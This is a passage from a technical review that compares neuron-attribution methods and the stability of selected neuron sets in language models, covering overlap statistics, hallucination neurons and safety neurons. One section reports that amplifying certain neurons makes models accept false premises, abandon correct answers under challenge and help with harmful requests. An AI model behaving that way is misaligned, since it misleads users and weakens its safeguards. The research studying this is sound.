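Probeless, the elastic net and the L1 probe form a cluster, and no pair outside that cluster has an overlap above 0.274. The average overlap over the fourteen pairs is 0.25, and the two methods in a typical pair share a little under 40% of their selected neurons.

The percentages are probably Jaccard overlaps, although Fan and colleagues define the pairwise comparison as a plain intersection, which would make 66% the share of units in common. They report less than 3% for the random ranking, and random lists of these sizes would on average have a Jaccard overlap of 2.0% but share 3.9% of their units. If the percentages are Jaccard overlaps, the two methods that agree most share about 80% of their units.

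The averages for BERT also look too low. In the table above, Probeless overlaps with the other five methods by 0.325 on average, but its published average is 0.269. Including the random ranking as a sixth comparison lowers the average to 0.275, and the same adjustment brings the elastic net, the L1 probe and intersection over union close to their published averages. AvgOverlap therefore probably includes the random ranking, which lowers every method's score by about a sixth.

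High agreement within the cluster isn't independent confirmation. The elastic net is an L1 probe with an extra penalty, so the two should agree. Fan and colleagues warn that a "lobby" of similar methods can skew a vote, and this happens in their own results. The elastic net beats Probeless when the L1 probe is the only voter, but the order reverses when intersection over union is the only voter.

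The agreement between Probeless and the two probes is more interesting, because Probeless involves no training. Fan and colleagues take it as a sign that all three pick out the same specialised units. The methods may also agree because they all favour units with large activations, as in the invented network in the previous section. Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because when Fan and colleagues divided the mean difference by the range of the unit's activations, the resulting lists still overlapped well with those of the elastic net and the L1 probe.

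The figure of 0.27 is also specific to BERT. Probeless had an AvgOverlap of 0.46 in both layers 1 and 6 of RoBERTa, and of 0.40 and 0.44 in the same layers of XLM-R. This comparison omits the last layer because the published values for BERT and XLM-R are identical for four of the six methods, which looks like a copying error. Agreement also varies with depth. Between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, NeuronVote fell from 0.544 to 0.391 for the elastic net and from 0.545 to 0.395 for the L1 probe, but only from 0.550 to 0.515 for Probeless. Fan and colleagues suspect that units in the last layers are highly correlated. This would fit the larger drops, because the L1 penalty chooses arbitrarily among similar units.

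### Two gradient-based methods on six tasks

All six of these methods compare activations with labels. Li and Subramani compare two methods that instead estimate a unit's effect on the output, RelP and EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). They use five newer models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and Qwen3-4B. EAP-IG is the variant of integrated gradients that uses a plain average of gradients. Both methods multiply a gradient by the same difference in activation between two prompts, so some agreement is built in.

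The six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something (indirect object identification, or IOI), answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers scored units at two levels. At the component level, a unit is a whole attention head or MLP block, and each model has 234 to 1,188 units. At the neuron level, each model has 229,376 to 350,208 units.

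For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units, then kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. This gave one set of units for each task, method and level.

The two methods' component scores on the same example had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36. The sets they selected for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, which means they had about 37% of components and 28% of neurons in common. But the neuron sets agree better relative to chance. The component sets contain somewhat under a tenth of all components, so chance would give an overlap of about 0.04, and 0.23 is five or six times that. The neuron sets contain roughly 1% of all neurons, so 0.16 is about thirty times the chance value.

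A higher correlation between the methods' scores did not guarantee a greater overlap between the sets of components they selected. The correlations were highest in the two Llama models, at 0.39 to 0.61, and lowest in the Gemma models, at 0.13 to 0.42. But even in the Llama models, the sets overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45.

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for building the sets. A neuron is included only if it ranks highly in half of the examples, so a method whose rankings vary more between examples produces a smaller set. For the hard ARC questions in Qwen3-4B, the published counts imply 276 neurons for EAP-IG and 1,902 for RelP. Even if RelP's set contained all 276, the Jaccard overlap could not exceed 0.15.

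Li and Subramani compare these overlaps with the overlap between the EAP-IG component sets of two different tasks, which averages 0.56. So at the component level, changing the method alters the selection more than changing the task does. Much of the overlap between tasks comes from the Gemma models, where almost all the components EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components contains about 24 components. Two random choices of 24 blocks out of 26 would overlap by 0.86 on average, so the sets of any two tasks must look alike.

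For neurons the order is reversed. The neuron sets for two different tasks hardly overlap (at most 0.19 in any model), except for the two halves of ARC, which overlap by 0.35 to 0.56. Two methods applied to the same task select sets that overlap by only 0.16 on average, but this is well above what two unrelated tasks typically share.

### What holds under both methods

Li and Subramani's main conclusions are about the sets' properties, not which units they contain. They measure consistency by reuse, the average share of an example's top 10% of units that are also in the task's set. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they zero its own set, minus the average loss when they zero another task's set. They measure necessity by comparing the damage from zeroing the set with the damage from zeroing random units, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy.

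| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Necessity (average) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Both methods show the central contrast between components and neurons. Largely the same components matter in every example of a task, but they matter about as much for other tasks. Few neurons recur from example to example, but those that do are much more specific to their task. The gaps remained small for components (1.6 and 6.9 points) and large for neurons (36.1 and 30.7 points) when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. IOI is an exception to the neuron result under both methods, because zeroing its neuron set leaves accuracy on IOI unchanged.

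The methods differ in how little task specificity they find in the components. RelP's gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1. EAP-IG's gaps in the Gemma models are only 0.4 and 1.1 points, which is unsurprising because it selects nearly the same MLP blocks for every task. Attention heads make up between 38% and 81% of the components RelP selects in the Gemma models, so its sets can differ more between tasks. A study that used only RelP on the Gemma models would have reported moderate specificity.

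The two methods differ most on necessity. EAP-IG's components seem to matter far more than random ones, and RelP's only slightly more. The figure of 0.56 is somewhat doubtful, though. Li and Subramani draw the random units from outside the selected set and try to match its mix of heads and MLP blocks, but EAP-IG often selects so many blocks that too few remain for a match. Its sets for addition in the Llama models contain all 28 MLP blocks, so the random units there can only be attention heads. Part of the measured necessity may therefore reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads.

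The methods also differ in where they locate the important units, with EAP-IG selecting more of them from earlier layers. They largely agree on which tasks and kinds of unit give consistent or specific sets. Li and Subramani checked this agreement in Gemma 2 2B, adding a third kind of unit, the features of a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that re-expresses activations as a larger number of rarely active features). Across tasks and kinds of unit, the two methods' results correlated at 0.92 for reuse, 0.87 for the specificity gap and 0.73 for necessity.

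### Changing the data instead of the method

To judge whether an overlap of 0.16 or 0.23 is low, we can keep the method fixed, change only the data, and measure how much the selection changes. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) did this for "safety regions", the parts of a model that supposedly make it refuse harmful requests.

The researchers tested four published approaches, which select different units. SNIP and Wanda, counted as one approach, score single weights. SNIP uses the estimated change in the model's loss, and Wanda uses the change in a layer's output. SafeNeuron scores rows and columns of weight matrices and keeps those that rank highly on every harmful request. NLSR trains a small set of add-on weights to make the model safer and keeps the largest of them. SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers. For each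 of the first three approaches, the researchers used the dataset from the original work and drew nine more of the same size from a public collection of harmful requests. Dataset sizes ranged from 128 to 2,000 examples across approaches.

They then divided the number of units in all ten regions by the number in at least one region. They repeated the calculation after removing units that the same method marked as important for harmless requests.

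| Method | Models | Overlap of all ten regions | After removing units important for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 4 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 4 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 4 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 3 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The researchers left out SafeLayer because they could not reproduce its results. With every dataset, they did find signs of a middle range of layers that separates harmful from harmless requests, but its exact boundaries moved when they changed the data.

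Li and colleagues call these overlaps low to moderate, but a ten-way overlap is a much stricter measure than the usual overlap between two sets. Suppose 80% of each region is a core that all ten share, and the rest appears in no other region. The ten-way overlap is then 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2) = 0.29, although any two regions overlap by 0.67. SNIP's lowest values are therefore compatible with substantial agreement between pairs.

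By this measure, switching between EAP-IG and RelP changes the selection more than switching between similar datasets usually does. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in models, units and behaviours, and new data alone can replace almost the entire selection, as in NLSR's 0.01 result on Mistral-7B. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also describes EAP-IG as finding significantly different circuits (sets of connections between components) on fresh samples from the same source. Some of the gap between EAP-IG and RelP may therefore be sampling noise that would also appear between two runs of EAP-IG on different samples.

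The overlap also depends on the kind of data. In one test of SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, adding a tenth dataset from the same collection as most of the others lowered the overlap by 3.3%. Adding the original dataset instead, which came from elsewhere, lowered it by 23.7%. With datasets that each covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda selected more similar regions for more similar datasets, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations are based on only five datasets, and some are not statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were between 0.12 and 0.28.

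A stable selection is not necessarily correct. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input, and the weight's size is the same for every dataset, which helps explain why Wanda is more stable than SNIP. A method that ignored the data would score a perfect 1. The right-hand column of the table shows that much of what the ten regions share is also important for harmless requests, which is another reason not to treat stability as evidence of correctness.

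### Why agreement figures differ so much

Overlap depends heavily on the size of the selected set. In Llama-2-7B, SNIP's ten-way overlap rose from 0.29 to 0.42 when Li and colleagues selected the top 9% of weights instead of the top 1%. Eswar and colleagues report overlaps of 0.63 to 0.68 between attribution methods, but they selected the top 30% of rows, for which chance alone gives 0.18. On Kuncheva's chance-corrected index, agreement between those methods is about 0.70, compared with about 0.27 for Li and Subramani's neuron sets. Chance therefore explains part of the difference between these two results, but not most of it.

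Some studies publish a random baseline, which makes their figures easier to interpret. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how much a circuit in GPT-2 small changes when researchers vary defensible choices, such as the ablation value and the wording of the prompt. The instability score was 0.27, only about a third lower than the 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

Agreement between methods depends partly on whether units are ranked within a layer or across the network, and on how coarse they are. Fan and colleagues rank the units of one layer at a time, so their methods can't differ on which layer is important. Li and Subramani rank neurons across the whole network, so two methods that favour different depths will select few of the same neurons. Methods also have fewer ways to differ when the units are coarser, as with the MLP blocks of the Gemma models.

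With fine-grained units, two selections can overlap little and still come from the same small pool. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) extracted 330 circuits from GPT-2 small for a single task, varying several search settings at once. Only 7 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. But only 464 appeared in any, so all 330 circuits excluded the same 98.6% of connections.

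A low overlap does not prove that two selections work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits for different groups of inputs overlapped by as little as 0.37 and still produced equivalent outputs on all groups.

Agreement also depends on how precisely researchers define the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that different prompt templates for the same task activated distinct circuits, so pooling several templates averages over different sets of important units, and two methods may weight them differently. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the neuron sets of EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by more than 0.3 only on addition, where every prompt has the same form. A uniform format isn't enough to produce that overlap, since the IOI prompts are just as uniform and the overlap on them stayed below 0.3. This may be because, in Li and Subramani's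 tests with sparse autoencoder features, the features that recur across IOI prompts seem to encode the template, while those that select the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

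## Do neurons found with a probe hold up under other tests?

The usual way to check a list of neurons is to train a probe on those neurons alone, which is partly circular if the list came from a probe. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that high accuracy can come from a good probe instead of a good list, and that even a good list may consist of neurons whose information the model doesn't use. They worked mainly with M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, so their measurements are now mostly of historical interest. But their argument still applies to a recent claim that a few dozen neurons can predict when a language model will give a false answer.

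### Good probes and good lists

Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 output dimensions of a layer in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by the greedy search of the Gaussian probe, and by Probeless, their mean-difference score. They did this for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages and three layers, 156 combinations in all. To separate the effect of the probe from the effect of the ranking, they tested every ranking with both probes. They also included a random ranking and a reversed version of each of the three, which puts the worst units first.

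Accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the quality of the ranking. In about half of the combinations, a probe with a reversed ranking matched or beat a probe with its own ranking for at least some set sizes. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed units than the linear probe with its own top-ranked units. One reason is that the Gaussian probe memorises well. When the researchers gave words arbitrary labels, its accuracy fell less than the linear probe's. In other combinations, few informative units had normally distributed activations, so the Gaussian probe failed and the linear probe beat it even when it used reversed units.

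Comparing rankings within a single probe avoids this problem. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's neurons than with its own when the sets were small, but better with its own when they were large. The Probeless ranking usually came third.

The top 100 units of the three rankings overlapped more than chance predicts. In every combination, the three lists shared more than the 1.7 units expected of random lists. The largest overlap was usually between the linear probe and Probeless, which also agreed well in Fan and colleagues' later comparison. But the rankings led to different conclusions about whether the model uses the same units for different languages. Probeless's lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of 100 units, against 13 expected by chance, while the Gaussian probe's lists rarely overlapped that much across languages.

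### Encoded and used information

To find out which units the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the selected units and looked at the word the model predicted. In most combinations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. The ranking used to select the units made little difference.

Shifting the units worked better than zeroing them. The researchers moved each selected unit from its average for one value of the property towards its average for another, such as from present to past tense, with larger steps for higher-ranked units. They counted a success when the model predicted the same word with a different value, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting Probeless's top 50 units made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions counted as successes. Zeroing the same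 50 units gave 1% and 0%.

The rankings were now in nearly the reverse of their order on probe accuracy. Probeless did best in most M-BERT combinations and the Gaussian probe did worst. For Spanish number in layer 12, Probeless reached a success rate of 40% with 80 units, compared with 23% for the linear probe with 150 and 16% for the Gaussian probe with 140. But on English tense the linear probe did slightly better than Probeless in all three layers, though it needed about twice as many units. In the newer model XLM-R, the two performed about equally well.

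However, this test favours Probeless, which ranks units by the difference between their averages. The intervention moves each unit by a multiple of that same difference, so for a property with two values, no other set of the same size would move the representation further than Probeless's top-ranked units. Probeless's lead may therefore come partly from making a larger change to the representation. The linear probe may have benefited too, because its list resembles Probeless's.

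Neuron A in the invented network already showed that the information a network encodes can differ from the information it uses. The M-BERT results add evidence that this difference can be large enough in a real model to change which ranking looks best.

### The hallucination-neuron claim

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. They measured each neuron's contribution with a score called CETT, the length of the vector the neuron adds divided by the length of the whole block's output:

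CETT = ‖aᵢvᵢ‖ / ‖a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …‖

CETT uses aᵢvᵢ, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, so it avoids the arbitrary scale of activations that affects mean difference. It ignores the direction of that vector, so two neurons that cancel each other out can both score highly. CETT is also an activation statistic that only measures a neuron's contribution to the output of one block, so a neuron with a high CETT may still have no effect on the model's answer.

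Gao and colleagues asked each model trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered incorrectly without declining to answer. They used GPT-4o to mark the words that contained the answer, then averaged CETT separately over those words and over the rest of the response. They trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to distinguish the answer words of false responses from everything else, and called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons". The strength of the penalty determines how many neurons are selected, and they chose the strength that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on new data and the model's TriviaQA performance with those neurons suppressed.

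In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons were H-neurons. That is about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and 160 in Mistral-7B. The table gives the probe's accuracy, averaged over the six models, and the accuracy of probes trained on the same number of random neurons.

| Questions | H-neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.8% | 62.4% |
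| NQ-Open (web searches) | 68.8% | 57.2% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| Questions about invented things | 80.9% | 62.3% |

H-neurons beat random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, where H-neurons reached 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%. The probes also worked on the base versions of the models, before instruction tuning. Gao and colleagues conclude from this that the neurons acquire their role in pre-training.

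They then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed false information in the prompt, dropped a correct answer when challenged, or helped with a harmful request. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose, though some rates dipped along the way. The increase was steeper in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues see all four behaviors as over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and regard hallucination as another form of it.

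Changing the neurons as well as reading them partly answers the objection that a probe can find information the model encodes but does not use. But the comparison with random neurons covered only detection, so scaling any 35 neurons might have had the same effect.

### Detection on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Detection has replicated on the same kind of question. In an independent replication on a personal website, Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, found 38 neurons in Gemma 3 4B that detect false TriviaQA answers with 76.5% accuracy, almost the same as the original 76.9%. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a version trained further for medicine. They reported AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen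 correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With between two and nine neurons, they obtained these results:

| Questions | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 0.628 | 0.612 |

The margins that Cavus and colleagues report on TriviaQA and BioASQ are not comparable to the original ones, although they say theirs are larger. The original margin is the accuracy of H-neurons minus that of random neurons, while theirs is AUROC minus 0.5. Random neurons would also score above 0.5, so only the original margin measures the benefit of selecting neurons.

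The advantage of selected neurons over random ones can be modest. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes could judge whether a sentence is grammatical from 0.01% of a model's neurons, or about ten, and even random subsets carried much of the signal. Neurons chosen with an L1 penalty did better, and their advantage grew as the sets got smaller. A few neurons can therefore be enough to detect a property even when the model also represents it elsewhere.

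Part of the hallucination signal may also reflect the length or form of a response rather than its truth. According to *Progress — March 16–25*, a log of the replication on Gemma 3 4B, CETT averaged over whole responses tracked response length more strongly than truth in 36 of the 38 neurons. The original probe uses only the answer words, which should weaken this effect, but false answers could still differ from correct ones in form.

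Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether detection carries over to very different tasks. They trained probes on each of six tasks and tested every probe on all six, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were TriviaQA, choosing the right summary of a legal ruling, judging the sentiment of financial news, school science questions, moral judgments, and spotting vulnerable code. AUROC averaged 0.783 when the training and test tasks were the same and 0.563 when they differed. The score dropped in every model, by 0.160 to 0.294. Probes trained on TriviaQA, the closest match to the original claim, averaged 0.589 on the other five tasks.

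Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they count every wrong answer as a hallucination, even in classification. If a model labels nearly all code as safe, its mistakes are the vulnerable samples, and a probe can find them by recognising vulnerable code. Such a probe would not transfer to moral judgments, and we would learn little about hallucination from it. The same problem could explain results far below chance, such as 0.210 for a probe trained on code and tested on moral judgments in Nemotron-4B. The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both require structured reasoning, but their shared multiple-choice format could also explain it.

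The study also changed the CETT score. Its version multiplies the activation by the length of the value vector but doesn't divide by the block's output, so the score varies with the overall size of that output. As Vaddi and Vaddi acknowledge, the original claim of transfer covered only question answering, and it holds up there. In Cavus and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 4B, a probe trained on TriviaQA reached 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open.

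### Which neurons the probe picks

A probe can succeed at detection with many different lists of neurons, so the claim that a particular list is the right one needs its own tests. The size of the list depends on the procedure. For Gemma 3 4B, the original study selected about 35 neurons and Nguyen 38, whereas Cavus and colleagues found nine or ten for TriviaQA. Cavus and colleagues computed CETT separately for answer words and other words, but gave each response a single label covering both. They also counted every neuron with a non-zero weight, including neurons that predict correct answers.

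The result also depends on the strength of the penalty. *Progress — March 16–25* records that when Nguyen loosened it by a factor of three, the probe selected 219 neurons and its accuracy rose by four points. So the 38 neurons did not contain all the signal, although the original study had tuned the penalty so that they would.

The neuron with the largest weight, number 4,288 in layer 20, shows that weights are a poor guide to importance. Its weight was 1.65 times that of the runner-up, but by itself it detected false answers with an AUROC of only 0.590, compared with 0.703 for the best single neuron. It dropped to fifth place with the looser penalty and disappeared from the list with a stricter one, where the probe still reached 69.5% accuracy. *Neuron 4288*, a separate page on the neuron, reports that it made the largest contribution to the probe's score in only 7.4% of examples.

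Cavus and colleagues tested the list itself in three ways on Gemma 3 4B. First, they looked for neurons outside the list whose scores correlate strongly with those of a selected neuron (above 0.7 or below −0.7). Second, they bootstrapped the training data, drawing five new samples with replacement, and compared the resulting lists. Third, they replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty and took an equally long list of the neurons with the largest weights.

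| Questions | Neurons selected | With a correlated partner | Jaccard overlap between resamples | Also chosen with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlated partner and only 3 also appeared on the L2 list. Cavus and colleagues attribute this to the L1 penalty, which tends to keep only one of several correlated neurons. The probe detects hallucination, but the neurons it selects are examples from larger groups.

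The first test shows that possible substitutes exist, but it does not show that they would work equally well. At a correlation of 0.7, one neuron accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Cavus and colleagues propose a more direct test, intervening on the partners as well, but they did not carry it out.

In the resampling results, a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 between lists of ten means that about six neurons recur, whereas two random lists from the model's 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. Some neurons are therefore reliably useful to an L1 probe, but a single published list would include several that the next sample would replace. The list can also change without new data. Vaddi and Vaddi changed only the random seed and found an average overlap of 0.467, which means that about 64% of the neurons stayed the same.

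The third test is the only one that changes the scoring method, and it produces the most disagreement. An overlap of one in ten shows that the exact list depends on the penalty. The other nine neurons could still be important under L2, because the test compares only the top ten, and a neuron ranked eleventh out of 348,160 counts as a miss.

The clearest evidence against a unique set of neurons comes from training probes on different question datasets. The lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open share none. Yet a probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so a probe can work on a second dataset even when a probe trained on that dataset selects entirely different neurons.

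A few neurons appear on more than one list. Neuron 4,146 of layer 16 is on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. Neuron numbers are comparable across the two models because MedGemma started from Gemma's weights. Cavus and colleagues suggest follow-up tests on this neuron, but note that it could be just another representative of a correlated group.

Gao and colleagues' main result, that a very small set of neurons is enough to detect hallucination, holds up in the retests. They call these neurons "hallucination-associated" and don't claim that no other neurons carry the signal. But they also describe the set as comprehensive enough to capture the signals that drive hallucination, and the retests contradict that.

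### What happens when the neurons are scaled

The strongest support for a causal role comes from the replication, which added the missing comparison with random neurons. In Nguyen's experiments, increasing the scaling factor of the 38 neurons from 0 to 3 made Gemma 3 4B follow false information in the prompt more often, from 64.2% to 70.5% of 1,000 questions. With eight random sets of 38 neurons, the rate stayed at about 66%. Scaling up the 38 neurons also increased the model's acceptance of false premises by 4.8 percentage points, and random neurons again had no clear effect. *Detection Is Not Enough*, a later page from the same project, reports that the increase in following false information is 4.5 percentage points when measured from the unmodified model instead of from a factor of 0.

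The effect was confined to a minority of questions. *Progress — March 16–25* reports that changing the factor never affected whether 862 of the 1,000 answers followed the prompt. Following the prompt also may not be a failure on this benchmark, FaithEval, because its scoring counts the answer given in the prompt as correct.

Tests of factual accuracy gave weaker results. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons in three models and found no significant change in the rate of wrong answers. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate by 0.19 percentage points within the task used to find them. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but are not sufficient to control it, and note that the original experiments measured over-compliance instead of factual accuracy. The two results are therefore compatible, but they cast doubt on the idea that a single over-compliance mechanism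 also produces false answers, since scaling the neurons affected over-compliance and left the rate of wrong answers almost unchanged.

Cavus and colleagues do report a significant effect on accuracy, and conclude that the neurons have causal control as a group even though no single list is unique. Their figures give limited support to this:

| Accuracy | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
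|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

The significance test compares the zeroed model with the unmodified one, not with the random control. In Gemma, zeroing random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost. Zeroing neurons that cause hallucination should also make the model more accurate, but here accuracy fell. Doubling them lowered accuracy too, which would make sense if any disturbance does slight damage. One possible explanation is that the lists include neurons with negative weights, which predict correct answers.

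Neither Nguyen, in the first round of experiments, nor Cavus and colleagues checked whether the interventions harmed the model's general abilities. Gao and colleagues wrote that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control, and that future methods would have to reduce hallucination without making the model less useful.

### Stable lists of safety neurons

A probe can also give a more stable list. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu et al., 2026) selects "safety neurons" with linear probes that distinguish harmful requests from harmless prompts, then retrains only those neurons to make the model refuse more attacks. It trains one probe per layer on each neuron's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and keeps neurons whose weight is positive and far above the layer's average, by three standard deviations in the default setting. It treats each output of a gated block's two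 input matrices as a neuron, so a hidden unit can enter the list through its gate term, its linear term or both. In Llama-3.2-1B, the published parameter counts imply about 700 selected neurons, or a quarter of a percent of the candidates.

Behrouzi and colleagues tested the stability of the lists in ten models. When they replaced one collection of harmful requests with another, the lists had an average Jaccard overlap of 90.2% (range 83.9% to 94.9%). When they kept the data and changed the random seed, the average was 76.8% (range 63.3% to 90.5%). These averages correspond to about 95% and 87% shared neurons. All of these figures are far above chance, but changing the seed alone would still put four of the ten models below the 70% that Cavus and colleagues suggest as a minimum for resampled data.

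A new dataset changes the list less than a new seed does, perhaps because the dataset test replaced only the harmful half of the data and kept the harmless prompts and the probe's settings. If those settings included the seed, training also started from the same random numbers for both lists. Changing the dataset and the seed together could well give an overlap below 76.8%.

Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the variation between seeds to neurons close to the threshold and to redundant neurons. Redundancy would make the variation a milder case of what happened with the hallucination neurons. The lists of neurons can differ between seeds only if training stops before it reaches the best-fitting weights or if several sets of weights separate the prompts equally well.

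NeST's lists are probably more stable partly because harmful requests are easier to tell apart from harmless prompts than false answers are from correct ones. The lists are also longer, and the threshold can keep several correlated neurons where a strong L1 penalty would tend to keep one. These are features of the task and the selection rule, so the higher overlap isn't evidence that models localise safety more sharply than hallucination.

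High overlap shows that the list doesn't depend on one particular collection of harmful requests. This is useful because Behrouzi and colleagues reuse a base model's list when they retrain versions of that model that others have adapted to new tasks. But every run used the same scoring rule, so the result can't show whether another method would choose these neurons, let alone whether the model relies on them to refuse.

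Both lists of neurons relied on the same harmless prompts from Natural Reasoning, a collection of reasoning questions. These prompts probably differ from harmful requests in topic, length and wording. A neuron that is less active on reasoning questions would therefore look like a safety neuron with either collection of harmful requests, and would increase the overlap between the two lists. Repeating the test with harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process instead of a person, would show how many of the selected neurons respond to harm.

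## Which broader conclusions survive when the neuron lists change?

Most researchers use a list of neurons to support a broader claim, such as how many neurons a behaviour takes, which layers they are in, or whether two abilities share them. Li and Subramani's contrast between reusable components and task-specific neurons held under two attribution methods. The evidence on other broader claims is patchier, because researchers often vary the model, the threshold or the type of ablation but not the attribution method.

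### A circuit that shrinks during training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b and ten copies of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. Their test sentences put a second noun between subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". They measured the agreement gap, which is the log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

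At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), they used RelP to rank the neurons at the subject noun and looked for the smallest top-k set that passes two tests. Setting those neurons to their average activations must remove at least half of the agreement gap. Replacing their activations with those from the same sentence in the other grammatical number must move the gap at least halfway to its value in that sentence.

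In Pythia-1b, which has 131,072 neurons, the smallest set fell from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and ended at 31 at step 143,000. Over the whole period, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 94.8%. In eight of the Pythia-410m runs, the set shrank from 345–766 neurons to 6–58. The other two runs had sudden setbacks in training and the set grew again, from 12 to 30 neurons in one and from 35 to 255 in the other.

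The version of RelP behind these numbers multiplies a neuron's activation by the modified gradient and ignores effects that pass through later feed-forward blocks. Yao and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

| Alternative score | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP with the difference in activation between two prompts | 50 | 944 |
| RelP including effects through later feed-forward blocks | 42 | 356 |
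| Integrated gradients | 44 | not given |

Including effects through later blocks changes 16% of the top 50 neurons (Jaccard overlap 0.72) but 65% of the top 1,024 (0.21). Two random lists of 1,024 would be expected to share at most eight neurons, so even the longer lists agree far more than chance.

Scores probably fall steeply near the top of the ranking and then level off. If a second method shifts every score by up to 0.02, a neuron with a score of 0.40 will stay near the top, but hundreds of neurons with scores around 0.02 will change rank. Part of the difference between methods is systematic. Yao and colleagues explain that their version gives too little weight to neurons that act through later blocks, while the alternative can credit both an early neuron and a later one for the same effect.

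They also assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for the final checkpoint of Pythia-1b. Averaging its activations removes 78% of the agreement gap, compared with 83% for the head and all the neurons in the same layers and positions. All 18 neurons rank in the top 35 under both versions of RelP and under integrated gradients. The RelP result is partly circular, because RelP supplied some of the candidates. The integrated gradients result is better evidence, although both methods multiply an activation by some form of gradient.

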